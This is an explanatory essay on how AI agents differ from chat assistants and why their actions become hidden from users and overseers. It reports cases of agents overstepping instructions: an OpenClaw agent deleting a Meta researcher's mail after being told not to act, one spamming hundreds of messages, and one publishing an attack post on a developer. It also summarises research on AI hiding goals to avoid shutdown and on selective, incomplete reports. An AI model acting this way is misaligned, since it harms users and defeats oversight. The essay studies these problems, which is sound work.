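# From chat assistants to AI agents: delegation, opacity and oversight

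## How an agent differs from a chat assistant

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a goal from a person or an organisation, then chooses and carries out actions to achieve it, such as searching websites, editing files, sending messages or paying for things. Most current agents run on large language models, the same technology that powers chat assistants. A chat assistant replies to a person's messages and leaves any action to that person. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses email to illustrate the difference. A chatbot helps to draft an email, whereas an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out how its user might want to reply, and send the reply on its own.

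The change from chat assistants to agents affects oversight, which is a person's ability to know what a system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. A person using a chat assistant reads the reply and decides what to do with it, but an agent may take fifty actions between receiving a goal and returning a summary, and its user may see none of them unless she looks for them.

Software agents are older than language models. In the 1990s, the term covered programs that sorted email or compared prices across online shops, mostly by following simple rules. Researchers also built agents around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, credits that research with the lasting idea that an agent needs commitments that persist over time.

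### The agent loop

In a chat exchange, a person types a message. Software passes it to the model, along with the conversation so far and some standing instructions from the company that runs the service. The model generates text, and the software displays it and waits for the person to reply. This arrangement provides a safeguard that nobody had to design, because a bad idea in the text has no effect until somebody acts on it.

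An agent runs the same sort of model in a loop:

1. A person states a goal. The surrounding software adds a list of the tools the model may use.
2. The model generates a plan, or at least a first step.
3. The model generates a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names an operation and its details (a flight search, say, with two cities and a date). The software reads the text and runs the operation.
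4. The software feeds the result back to the model, whether that is a list of fares, a web page or an error message.
5. The model generates the next step in the light of the result, and may change the plan. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, often many times.
6. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer in place of another tool call, when the software reaches a limit on time or money, or when a person steps in.

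*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agent research up to August 2026, traces the loop to early methods such as ReAct, which had a model alternate between written reasoning, actions and observations. It also lists ways the loop can fail. The model can pick the wrong subgoal or get the details of a call wrong, which may book the wrong week without producing an error. It can also miss that a result is incomplete or comes from an attacker, lose track of where things stand, or stop for the wrong reason.

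An agent can decide for itself when its work is finished. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says that its Computer-Using Agent, a model that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, keeps clicking and typing until it decides that the task is complete or that it needs the user.

### One trip, arranged twice

Suppose an employee has $1,500 for a three-night conference trip and asks a chat assistant for a plan. It suggests an airline and a hotel at the venue, and gives a rough total. On the airline's site, she sees that the cheapest fare is non-refundable, remembers a meeting that might move, and decides to pay $90 more for a flexible ticket. Before buying anything, she checks the conference page and finds a $350 registration fee that the rough total left out, so she asks the assistant for cheaper hotels. Because she makes each choice herself, she knows what she bought and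 what she turned down.

Now she gives the job to an agent with access to her calendar, a browser and a company card. The agent reads the dates from the calendar, searches for flights and buys the cheapest ticket, which is non-refundable, for $620. It reserves the conference hotel at $260 a night, $780 in all. Then it opens the registration page and finds the fee, which would bring the total to $1,750. It cancels the hotel, books a room forty minutes from the venue at $140 a night, pays the fee, and reports that the trip is booked for $1,390, $110 under budget.

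Everything in that report is true, but the employee doesn't learn from it that the flexible ticket would also have fitted, at a total of $1,480, or that the agent gave up the conference hotel because it found out about the fee late. She could probably discover this if the software kept a record of each search and purchase, but she would first have to suspect that the report had left something out.

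An agent that asked before each payment would have helped somewhat, because she could have refused the non-refundable ticket. But neither she nor the agent would have known about the fee at that point, and a $620 flight looks fine on a $1,500 budget. In the chat version, payment came last, after all the facts were in, whereas the agent paid at the third step.

### Model, harness and environment

Zhu and Cai divide an agent system into four parts rather than treating it all as "the AI". They write it as *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*), where *M* is the model, *H* the harness, *E* the environment, and *U* the user or institution that delegates authority.

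In the trip, the model is the part that generates text, such as an instruction to buy the $620 fare, but that text does nothing by itself. The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, stores memory, holds the card details, operates the browser and controls which tool calls go through. The environment is everything the actions can change, which here includes the airline's and hotel's booking systems and the conference's attendee list.

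If the harness has no payment card, the same model can only recommend flights. The model may lose track of a spending limit in its instructions after forty steps, whereas a limit on the card blocks any payment that would break the budget, whatever text the model generates. Because the harness runs every tool call, it can also record each one in a log that doesn't depend on the model's account of its own work.

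How much a reader can learn from such a log depends on how the agent interacted with its environment. Zhu and Cai compare structured calls with mouse clicks. A structured call names an operation and its arguments, so the receiving service can check and record them. The meaning of a click depends on the window layout and whatever else was on the screen at the time. Clicks work with almost any software, but they are harder to check afterwards.

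Performance also depends on the whole system. Zhu and Cai's example is SWE-agent, a research system that gave a model commands and feedback suited to finding and editing code. Its score of 12.5% on a set of real software problems is now out of date, but its developers also found that the design of the interface materially changes what a model does, which still matters to anyone comparing agents. Zhu and Cai observe that people call a system "more agentic" when it has a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task or a more consequential environment. None of these implies the others, and a weak model may, for example, have access to a company's passwords.

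### Three ways in which systems differ

For the same reason, Zhu and Cai place systems on three dimensions and reject ranking them all on a single scale of autonomy.

*Delegated authority* concerns which changes a system may make and whose permission it needs. A system with little authority recommends actions. With more, it can take reversible actions if they are approved, and with the most, it can make changes directly.

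*Persistence over time* ranges from a single reply, through tasks that can pause and resume, to duties that recur for months. Zhu and Cai warn that the term covers several different things. A system can remember past conversations, keep an unfinished task open, or retain its permission to act after the original request is over. Retained permission carries a risk that memory alone doesn't. If the employee's agent keeps her card and books every future trip, it may continue to apply a travel policy that her company has since changed. An agent also has to be more reliable when it repeats a task. If it gets one trip right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets *k* trips in a row right with probability *p*^*k*. At 90% per trip, the chance of getting ten in a row right is about 35%.

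*Closeness to real consequences*, which Zhu and Cai call environmental coupling, ranges from simulations that a researcher can reset, through limited live services, to shared social and physical settings where effects are hard to undo. An agent that books real flights can strand a traveller, while an equally capable agent working on a replica of the airline's website cannot.

The case for treating the dimensions as independent is conceptual and includes no measurements of how often the three change together. In products they probably often do, since a company that builds an agent to run all day usually wants it to accomplish something. But in some current products, one clearly changes without the others.

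### Where current products sit

Chat assistants and agents are two ends of a range, and ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, can now take actions. It can update events in a user's iCloud calendar and send iCloud email, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). Chat products also keep memories of their users. In May 2026 OpenAI made the default ChatGPT more personal. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), this change could increase both people's reliance on ChatGPT and its access to their lives.

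OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* presented a separate agent with its own browser, as a research preview. In July 2025 the company built it into ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gave a sample request: planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. ChatGPT Work followed in July 2026. Reviewers at Ars Technica had found that tasks in the earlier agent mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new tool can stay with a project for hours. Users connect it to their email, calendars and files. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, ChatGPT decides when to use a connection unless the user specifies one. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT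 tool for all things work related*, OpenAI stresses that users choose what the tool can access, when it checks in and when it needs approval.

A typical coding agent has considerable authority, but within an isolated environment. It searches a body of code, edits files and runs tests there, then returns a "diff", a line-by-line list of its changes, for a person to accept or reject. Mistakes are often reversible. Zhu and Cai consider this kind of work unusually easy to inspect, though tests cover only part of what the software should do, and tests the agent wrote can be based on the same mistaken assumptions as its code.

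The consumer agents of autumn 2026 run for longer and handle more of a person's affairs. OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called Dots, on 29 September. Each works from its own cloud computer, which the user can watch at any time, and can reach more than 4,000 apps (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication; his agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. On 2 December the company extended Dots to a cheaper subscription. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a price cut on a television its user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), and US subscribers can approve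 and complete purchases inside ChatGPT.

Ferreira would call that television example proactive. Most agents, however many steps they take, start because of a request, a schedule or some other outside trigger. A proactive agent watches a situation and judges whether to begin. When a Dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help, but Riley reports that it can then only read from the user's apps, not send messages or change anything. In this mode, a Dot has high persistence but very little authority. OpenAI's Presence agents for businesses are nearly the reverse. Each works on live customer problems, but OpenAI limits it to one job, such as resolving billing issues, and to the system access that job requires.

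Muse, which Facebook's parent company Meta released in the US on 8 September, covers most of the range from chat assistant to agent. People can simply talk to it or give it tasks. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) describes users who had it cancel forgotten subscriptions or negotiate a lower internet bill. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent keeps working after its user closes the app, and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval, such as before sending an email or making a purchase. A separate agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse does that reaches the internet. Meta also promises a complete audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do. However, the owners of the websites Muse uses have not delegated anything to it, and they can refuse it access, as Amazon did.

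Much of this information comes from the companies that sell the products. Zhu and Cai treat a product launch as evidence that an interface exists, but not that it is reliable. The same caution should apply to a promise of a complete audit trail.

### Delegation, autonomy and opacity

Arguments about agents tend to run three words together, and they are worth pulling apart.

*Delegation* means handing over a task together with the authority to decide how to do it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had this in mind when he compared giving work to a Dot with giving it to an engineer or a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. In Ferreira's account, the principal can withdraw the delegated authority. The principal need not be the one who assigns a particular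 task. If the employee's agent passes the hotel search to a second agent, the second agent still acts on the employee's behalf, even though the first agent assigned the search.

*Autonomy* is how far a system decides and acts without asking a person. *Opacity* is how much the responsible person cannot find out about what a system did, could do or was allowed to do.

Delegation, autonomy and opacity can vary independently. The employee could give two agents the same authority over her trip but different degrees of autonomy, with one asking before every payment and the other never asking. Ferreira's example of a program that learns a game by playing against itself has plenty of autonomy but no principal. A coding agent may work for an hour without asking a question, on a task its user delegated completely, and still have low opacity because it leaves a full record of its tool calls along with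 the diff. A chat assistant with no authority and no ability to act can still be quite opaque. If it recommends a hotel, the user may be unable to find out whether a remark it stored months ago changed the recommendation.

The literature doesn't use these words consistently. For Ferreira, an agent is autonomous only if nobody holds authority over it as its principal, so neither Muse nor a Dot counts as autonomous, however long it runs unattended. Zhu and Cai define autonomy as sustained control in pursuit of a goal *under delegated authority*. Both definitions suit their purposes, but either one makes it hard to ask whether an agent's user is uninformed because the system acts without asking or because she handed the decisions over. Ferreira's definition doesn't allow autonomy and delegation to occur together, while Zhu and Cai's makes delegation part of autonomy.

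## What an agent does out of its user's sight

The employee whose agent booked her conference trip didn't know several things about it, for different reasons. Nobody asked her whether the ticket should be refundable, and the agent cancelled the better hotel partway through a long series of steps, when she wasn't watching. We need to distinguish these gaps in her knowledge before we can say whether autonomy or delegation causes them, because a record that fills one may not help with another.

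### Why the model produced what it did

One kind of opacity predates agents and is also found in chat assistants. A language model computes its output from billions of numbers learned in training, and even its developer can rarely say why those numbers led to one answer rather than another. Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert's *Reckoning with AI Agents*, which summarises a 2025 symposium in Oxford, notes that agents inherit this problem from the models they run on. It affects the user, the company that sells the product and the model's developer. The developer could keep a complete record by saving every number in the calculation, but nobody knows how to work out the reason for an answer from that record.

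If a chat assistant recommends a hotel, the employee doesn't need to know why, because she can look the hotel up and judge for herself. An agent's unexplained output may be a payment that she finds out about later, so not knowing the reason matters more. Even if anyone could see exactly why the model had picked the $620 fare, she would still have been doing something else while the agent paid for it. Five further kinds of opacity come from action and initiative, and all of them would remain even if researchers completely understood neural networks.

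### Choices the request left open

An employee's request for a three-night trip on $1,500 leaves out nearly everything that matters to her, such as whether the ticket should be changeable and how far she is willing to commute. A chat assistant also fills in these gaps, but she encounters them again when she books the trip herself and has to pick a fare. When an agent picks the fare, she doesn't know there was a choice. This is worse than not knowing what the agent chose, because she has no reason to ask.

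A broad request leaves more for the agent to decide. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) describes Jack Luo, a computer science student in California who set up OpenClaw. This free program connects a language model to its user's accounts and takes orders through messaging apps. Luo wanted to explore what it could do, so he told it to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, and other platforms. The agent made him a profile on a dating site where agents look for matches on their users' behalf, and began screening potential dates. Luo was looking for love, but he said the profile didn't show who he really was. His instruction was arguably broad enough to cover a dating site, though he hadn't thought of one when he gave it.

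An action log would show part of this. It would list the ticket purchase and, if the harness keeps search results, the other fares available at the time. But it wouldn't mark the purchase as a decision the employee might have wanted to make. The model's written reasoning may or may not mention the trade-off. Neither record would show that she wanted a flexible ticket because her meeting could move, since nobody asked her about it.

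### More steps than anyone reads

An agent reads and writes much more text between a request and its result than a chat assistant does. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled sets of transcripts that were each about 100,000 tokens long (a token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word). In the set made from ordinary chats, joined end to end to reach that length, people had written about 257 of the 519 messages. In the set made from research agents' runs, a person had written one message, and about 310 turns of reasoning, searching and reading followed it.

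A transcript of that size is roughly 75,000 words if it is all prose, and would take about five hours to read. Wang and colleagues selected runs of about this length, so it isn't an average, but longer runs are common. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses software and research tasks on which agents can run for hours. On two of its three test sets, a run typically produces several hundred thousand tokens.

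The harness usually records an agent's intermediate steps, and the user could open that record, but she doesn't because reading it would take longer than booking the trip herself. Watching live also takes too long, and it requires her to react at the agent's pace. The agent might cancel one hotel and book another in under a minute. Simon and colleagues report that participants in the Oxford symposium said strictly insisting on a human in the loop often defeats the purpose of an agent.

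These steps are therefore hidden mainly from busy users. An investigator with a reason to look could find most of the steps in a day.

### Instructions that drop out of a long run

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at a time. An agent's harness sends the model the goal, the earlier steps and their results on every pass through the loop, so the text keeps growing. When the text nears the limit, the harness has a model summarize the run so far, discards the older text and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

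In Wang and colleagues' formulation, compaction starts once ℓ(*H*) ≥ α*L*, where ℓ(*H*) is the length of the history *H* in tokens, *L* is the size of the window, and α is a fraction that the harness's developer chooses. A compactor *C* then replaces *H* with a much shorter text, *C*(*H*). An instruction missing from *C*(*H*) no longer affects the model unless the harness also keeps it in a file that it reloads.

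Suppose the employee had begun by telling the agent, "Don't cancel anything without asking me." After the agent has read thirty pages of fares and hotel terms, the summary might include the dates, the budget and the bookings so far but omit that instruction. The agent would then cancel the hotel with no sign that it was breaking a rule, and the employee would assume the rule still held.

Something like this apparently happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. She had tried OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox, where it behaved well. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asks the agent what it is doing, and over the next three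 minutes she tells it three times to stop, while it keeps issuing commands to clear out older mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that the instruction was in the chat, not in the memory file that survives compaction. The agent added it to that file afterwards. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

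The outline is solid, but nearly all of it rests on Yue's own posts. The extent of the damage is less clear. The researcher Kate Crawford told a conference audience that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it attempted to delete emails. The cause isn't certain either. Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as wondering whether she had missed one. Compaction also doesn't obviously explain why the agent carried on after her new messages, which were minutes old. Readers told her that OpenClaw obeys a plain "stop", but she hadn't sent that word on its own.

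Wang and colleagues recreated the situation under controlled conditions. They instructed an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to review an inbox but not to act until told. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message asked the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, always after compaction.

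The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). When the team repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, using the same summaries and inboxes, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. So losing the instruction caused many of the deletions, but not all of them. A summary can also change the task. In one session that the paper reproduces, "suggest deletions" had become a plan to delete promotional and spam email. These results make Yue's diagnosis plausible, though the experiment can't confirm it for her inbox.

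How often compaction loses instructions depends heavily on which instructions are counted. Wang and colleagues studied instructions about how to do a task that stay in force for the rest of the session, which they call side constraints. They inserted these into long transcripts, and on average 17% survived. Salle and colleagues found that 81% of the 269 constraints users had stated in 44 real coding sessions survived the next compaction. Part of the gap arises because their count includes descriptions of what to build, and compaction lost 6% of those. It lost about 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of instructions on what to leave alone. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, since Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models and usually stated each constraint once, at the very start of the transcript.

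Salle and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because an agent can recover what it is building by rereading its files, while an order to leave something alone exists only in the conversation. Losses also accumulate, because each new summary draws on the last one. On one programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the rules on average and the tenth omitted 1.9, even though the harness explicitly prompted for constraints that should persist. Models differed greatly, with GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.7 of the three rules per compaction and Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.5. Newer models have replaced both and may do better.

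The same experiments show why a user is unlikely to notice. For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to judge, task scores barely changed however early the harness began to compact. A person who judged the agent by its results would therefore have seen no sign that some of the rules were gone.

A record of the lost instruction usually exists. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction*, the full history stays on disk, compaction changes only what the model receives next, and the control screen marks the point where it happened. In principle, a user can compare the full history with the compacted version. But if the summary takes too long to generate, the harness may drop older messages without a new summary and record this only in its technical logs, not in the chat. In some sessions that use OpenAI's own compaction service, part of what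 comes back is encrypted, so the user can't read everything the model receives, even though she can still read everything she and the agent wrote.

Crawford responded to the Yue case by calling for an end-to-end audit of what agents do. If an agent's history is saved on disk, such an audit could probably establish what happened to an instruction. But the audit would come after the deletions, and when an agent is halfway through an inbox, someone needs to notice the omission straight away.

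### Permissions that nobody has added up

A user may also not know what an agent *could* do. The employee connected a calendar, a browser and a company card, and each connection seemed reasonable to her. But if the browser is still signed in to her email, the agent can also read the login codes that other websites send there, and may be able to use them to get into accounts she never meant to share. No single permission screen listed that ability, because it came from the combination of browser access and a signed-in email account.

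Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, call this "capability opacity", meaning that no organised record exists of what an agent can reach, keep in memory, alter or hand on to others, or of what it could later prove about its actions. They start from the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that security teams use to look for known weaknesses. Such a list might show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval or what its passwords give access to. An agent's authority is determined only at run time, by the combination of tools, credentials, memory and approval rules that different people may have set.

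Chris Boyd, a software engineer, had been using OpenClaw to compile a morning news digest. He then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, which in practice let it message anybody. It sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other people in his contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

Like the employee who uses an agent, the employer's security staff and the agent's developer may not know what it is connected to. This information is scattered across account settings, tool descriptions and configuration files, and often nobody has put it together. An action log is no substitute, because it shows only the powers the agent has used.

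Dutta and Moharir propose a standard inventory to fill the gap. It lists, among other things, an agent's tools, the scope of its credentials, what it remembers, which actions need approval, which other agents it can pass work to, and what it logs. They filled one in for 13 open-source agents, seven of which combined a high level of autonomy with powerful tools. They also scored the agents out of 100 on how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident. The coding agents averaged 34.6, and agents that answer questions from collections of documents averaged 21.0. The scores are calculated by rule from the inventories, so they reflect what each project documents about itself as well as what it does. Still, they are low enough to be evidence against assuming that agents keep good records by default.

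A completed inventory can go out of date quickly. Dutta and Moharir use the term "authority drift" for changes in what an agent may do while its model and code stay the same, for example when someone adds a tool that can write to files or removes an approval step. Their software identified all 33 such changes that they made to their inventories. The test was limited, because each change was already recorded in the inventory that the software compared. If the employee connects a new account and nobody updates the inventory, the software won't detect the change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their method depends on accurate inventories.

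### Work that nobody asked for

In a chat, the person has just typed something and is paying attention when the reply arrives. An agent that starts work by itself may act when she is not expecting anything from it. Suppose the employee's agent still has her card a week after the booking, finds a cheaper room at two in the morning and switches hotels. She might not look at her bookings again until she lands.

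OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a harness that, by default, wakes the agent every 30 minutes and prompts it to follow any checklist the user has left. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a set code and the user sees no message. The agent can also complete substantive work and mark it as not worth a notification. The harness then gives the model the latest such outcome as background for the next conversation. The defaults are cautious, with an instruction in the standard prompt not to revive old tasks and no regular inbox or calendar checks unless somebody sets them up. If a user does set up these checks, the agent works dozens of times a day and may rarely notify the user.

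The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is a software developer's account of how far this can go. He had rejected code that an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and the agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. The agent's anonymous operator later said that they had neither told it to attack him nor read the post before it was published. They had told the agent to create its own scheduled reminders, to find projects and fix bugs in them, and to blog about its work so that they wouldn't have to receive messages. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

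If that account is true, the attack was hidden from the operator, the one person who could have stopped it. The operator had set up the agent to act without asking. But the account may not be true. The developer estimates a 75% probability that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the post, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. He bases the first figure partly on the pace of the work, since the code submission, the attack and a later apology all fell within one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity. These are a victim's estimates from partial evidence, though he lists what supports each possibility.

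Better evidence may exist, but outsiders don't have it. The public can see what the agent did on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, but only those messages to the agent that its operator chose to publish. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Even the operator seems to have lost track of part of the set-up. The agent's personality file contained an invitation for the agent to edit it, as well as the line "Don't stand down", and the operator didn't know when that line had appeared. A dated history of changes to the file would have shown this and taken little effort to keep.

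An agent that takes initiative can also decide not to act. Ferreira calls the question of whether, when and how to act the "activation problem". In his example, a personal agent receives a serious warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. It has to choose which to raise now, which to hold back and which to summarise later. A user who hears only about the work system can't tell whether the agent judged the other two unimportant or failed to notice them.

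An ordinary action log won't help her, because holding back involves no tool call. Ferreira argues that an agent should leave a trace when it holds back as well as when it acts. For the employee, that trace might be a line noting that the flexible fare fell to $640 on Tuesday and that the agent did nothing because she already had a ticket. His paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether such traces would be accurate or whether anyone would read them.

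## The view that autonomy is the source of the opacity

The most direct explanation for what the employee didn't know about her trip is that the agent never asked her. If it had stopped to ask which fare she wanted, she would have known there was a choice. On this view, people lose track of an agent because it decides and acts by itself, and the remedy is to give it less autonomy. The researchers who come closest to this view wrote mainly about risk and mean different things by autonomy, so the claim about knowledge has to be pieced together from their work.

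### Control that passes to the system

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They rank systems by how much the model determines the steps a program takes. The last column of the table below applies their scale to the conference trip.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | In the trip |
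|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does | Everything | The program displays the model's description of a hotel |
| Router | Which ready-made path the program takes | How each path works | The model sends a request to the flight form or the hotel form |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its details | What the functions do | The model fills in the cities and dates of a flight search |
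| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when, how, and whether to go on | Which functions exist | The model searches, books, cancels and rebooks |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing | The model writes a program to book through a site for which nobody gave it a tool |

At the lower levels, a developer has written out the possible paths, so a person can read the code before the program runs and learn what it might do. A multi-step agent's sequence of steps doesn't exist until the run is under way, and at the top level even the list of possible actions isn't fixed in advance. The employee knows the decisions she made herself, and someone can look up those a developer wrote into the program, but she can learn about the model's decisions only by watching or by checking afterwards. This difference connects Mitchell and colleagues' scale to opacity, though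 they don't put the point this way.

Mitchell and colleagues consider how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, efficiency and privacy. It can raise or lower efficiency, since an accurate agent saves time and an inaccurate one leaves errors to fix. They find that it increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. Errors cascade from one step to the next, and actions that each look safe can combine to cause harm, while by design nobody oversees each action. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. They conclude that semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit than fully autonomous ones.

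The paper argues from a review of research, news and marketing, and it doesn't measure harm at each level. It also leaves unclear where the top level begins. It opposes systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". An ordinary coding agent writes and runs code, which would put it in the table's last row, but it often runs that code in an isolated environment, which is a predefined constraint.

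### Systems without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) are more worried about goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they divide agency into three parts: the range of actions open to a system, its intelligence, and its goal-directedness, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others. They argue that a system needs all three to threaten human control in the ways they fear.

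Goals can make an AI more opaque by giving it a reason to hide things. Training may leave an AI with a goal that nobody intended. If people would shut the AI down on discovering that goal, hiding the goal helps the AI achieve it. Testing could make this worse, because developers who weed out the deceptive systems they catch may be selecting for those they can't catch. Examining a model's internal workings may reveal deception, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it can't certify that there is none.

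If that is right, even a patient investigator with a complete action log could not find out some of what people don't know about an agent. But the argument is mostly about systems much more capable than those of 2025, although the paper also cites experiments in which existing models deceived people. The gaps in the employee's knowledge can all be explained without a hidden goal, and so can the loss of Summer Yue's instruction when her agent compacted its history.

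Their alternative, which they call Scientist AI, explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. Asked a question *x*, it estimates the probability of an answer *y* given the data *D* on which it trained:

*Q*(*y* | *x*) ≈ *P*(*y* | *x*, *D*)

It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Its training data distinguish "someone wrote that the hotel is quiet" from "the hotel is quiet", so it learns to treat what people say as evidence rather than simply imitating them. The employee could ask it how likely her meeting was to move and then choose a fare herself.

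Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea formally. Training never rewards the predictor for what its answers bring about in the world. If a task requires action, a separate program supplies it, using explicit criteria that people can audit. The predictor also acts as a guardrail. Let *p* be the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer, and *p*₀ the probability if it withholds the answer. The system withholds it when

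log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − log[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] > α,

where α sets how much added risk is acceptable. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail. The idea is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors are rare among all the possible ones, and nothing in the training favours them.

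The step that separates claims from facts is only a list of requirements, not a working algorithm. The proof also doesn't cover people who build the predictor into an agent, which the 2025 paper says would be easy because a program could repeatedly query the predictor for what someone pursuing a goal would do next, and then do it. Removing goals also wouldn't make the model itself transparent. According to the 2025 paper, many of the system's quick answers will probably remain uninterpretable, though a user could ask for increasingly detailed explanations. So the proposal mainly addresses concealment, and would do less to help people understand why a model produced a particular answer.

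### From operator to observer

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy, each named after the role it leaves to the user. They illustrate the levels with one hypothetical request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model, the tools and the computer the same at every level.

1. *Operator.* The user plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code.
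2. *Collaborator.* The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. They divide the tasks between them, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. *Consultant.* The agent leads, and asks the user about preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. *Approver.* The agent shows its plan but doesn't invite comments. It contacts the user only when it needs something like a password, or a signature on a consequential action.
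5. *Observer.* The agent does everything. The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The handling of paywalled articles shows how users might lose knowledge as an agent gains autonomy. When the collaborating agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides they can do without it. At the approver level, the agent asks for passwords where it needs them and otherwise ignores articles it can't open. The two final reports could be identical, but only the first user would know that an article was missing, because the agent had told them.

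Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. By contrast, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy arrive as AI becomes more capable. A survey of software developers is consistent with autonomy being a choice. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in their ratings of how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between 11 kinds of activity explained 2.1%. The other 70.3% was unexplained, and the ratings were self-reported.

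The separation is harder to maintain in measurement. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then with more help each round until it succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its level. A better model might need less help and so get a higher level, even if it was designed to consult its user just as often.

Still, if autonomy causes opacity and is at least partly a setting, developers and users can reduce opacity without waiting for a different kind of model.

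### Same task, more autonomy

Researchers can test this view by increasing an agent's autonomy while keeping the task, model, tools and records the same. If the view is right, people should then know less about what happened.

The closest test so far is an experiment in which 54 students each built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent edited the student's code directly, while chatbot users wrote the code themselves or adapted general snippets from the chatbot. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found that the agent helped students complete the website but left them with a poorer understanding of their own code. According to a summary in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), agent users scored substantially lower on questions about what the code contained and what it was for. They were also no better prepared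 to extend the site without the agent. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, though they may have been less engaged to begin with. Users reported weaker understanding with the agent but preferred it because it was quick and easy.

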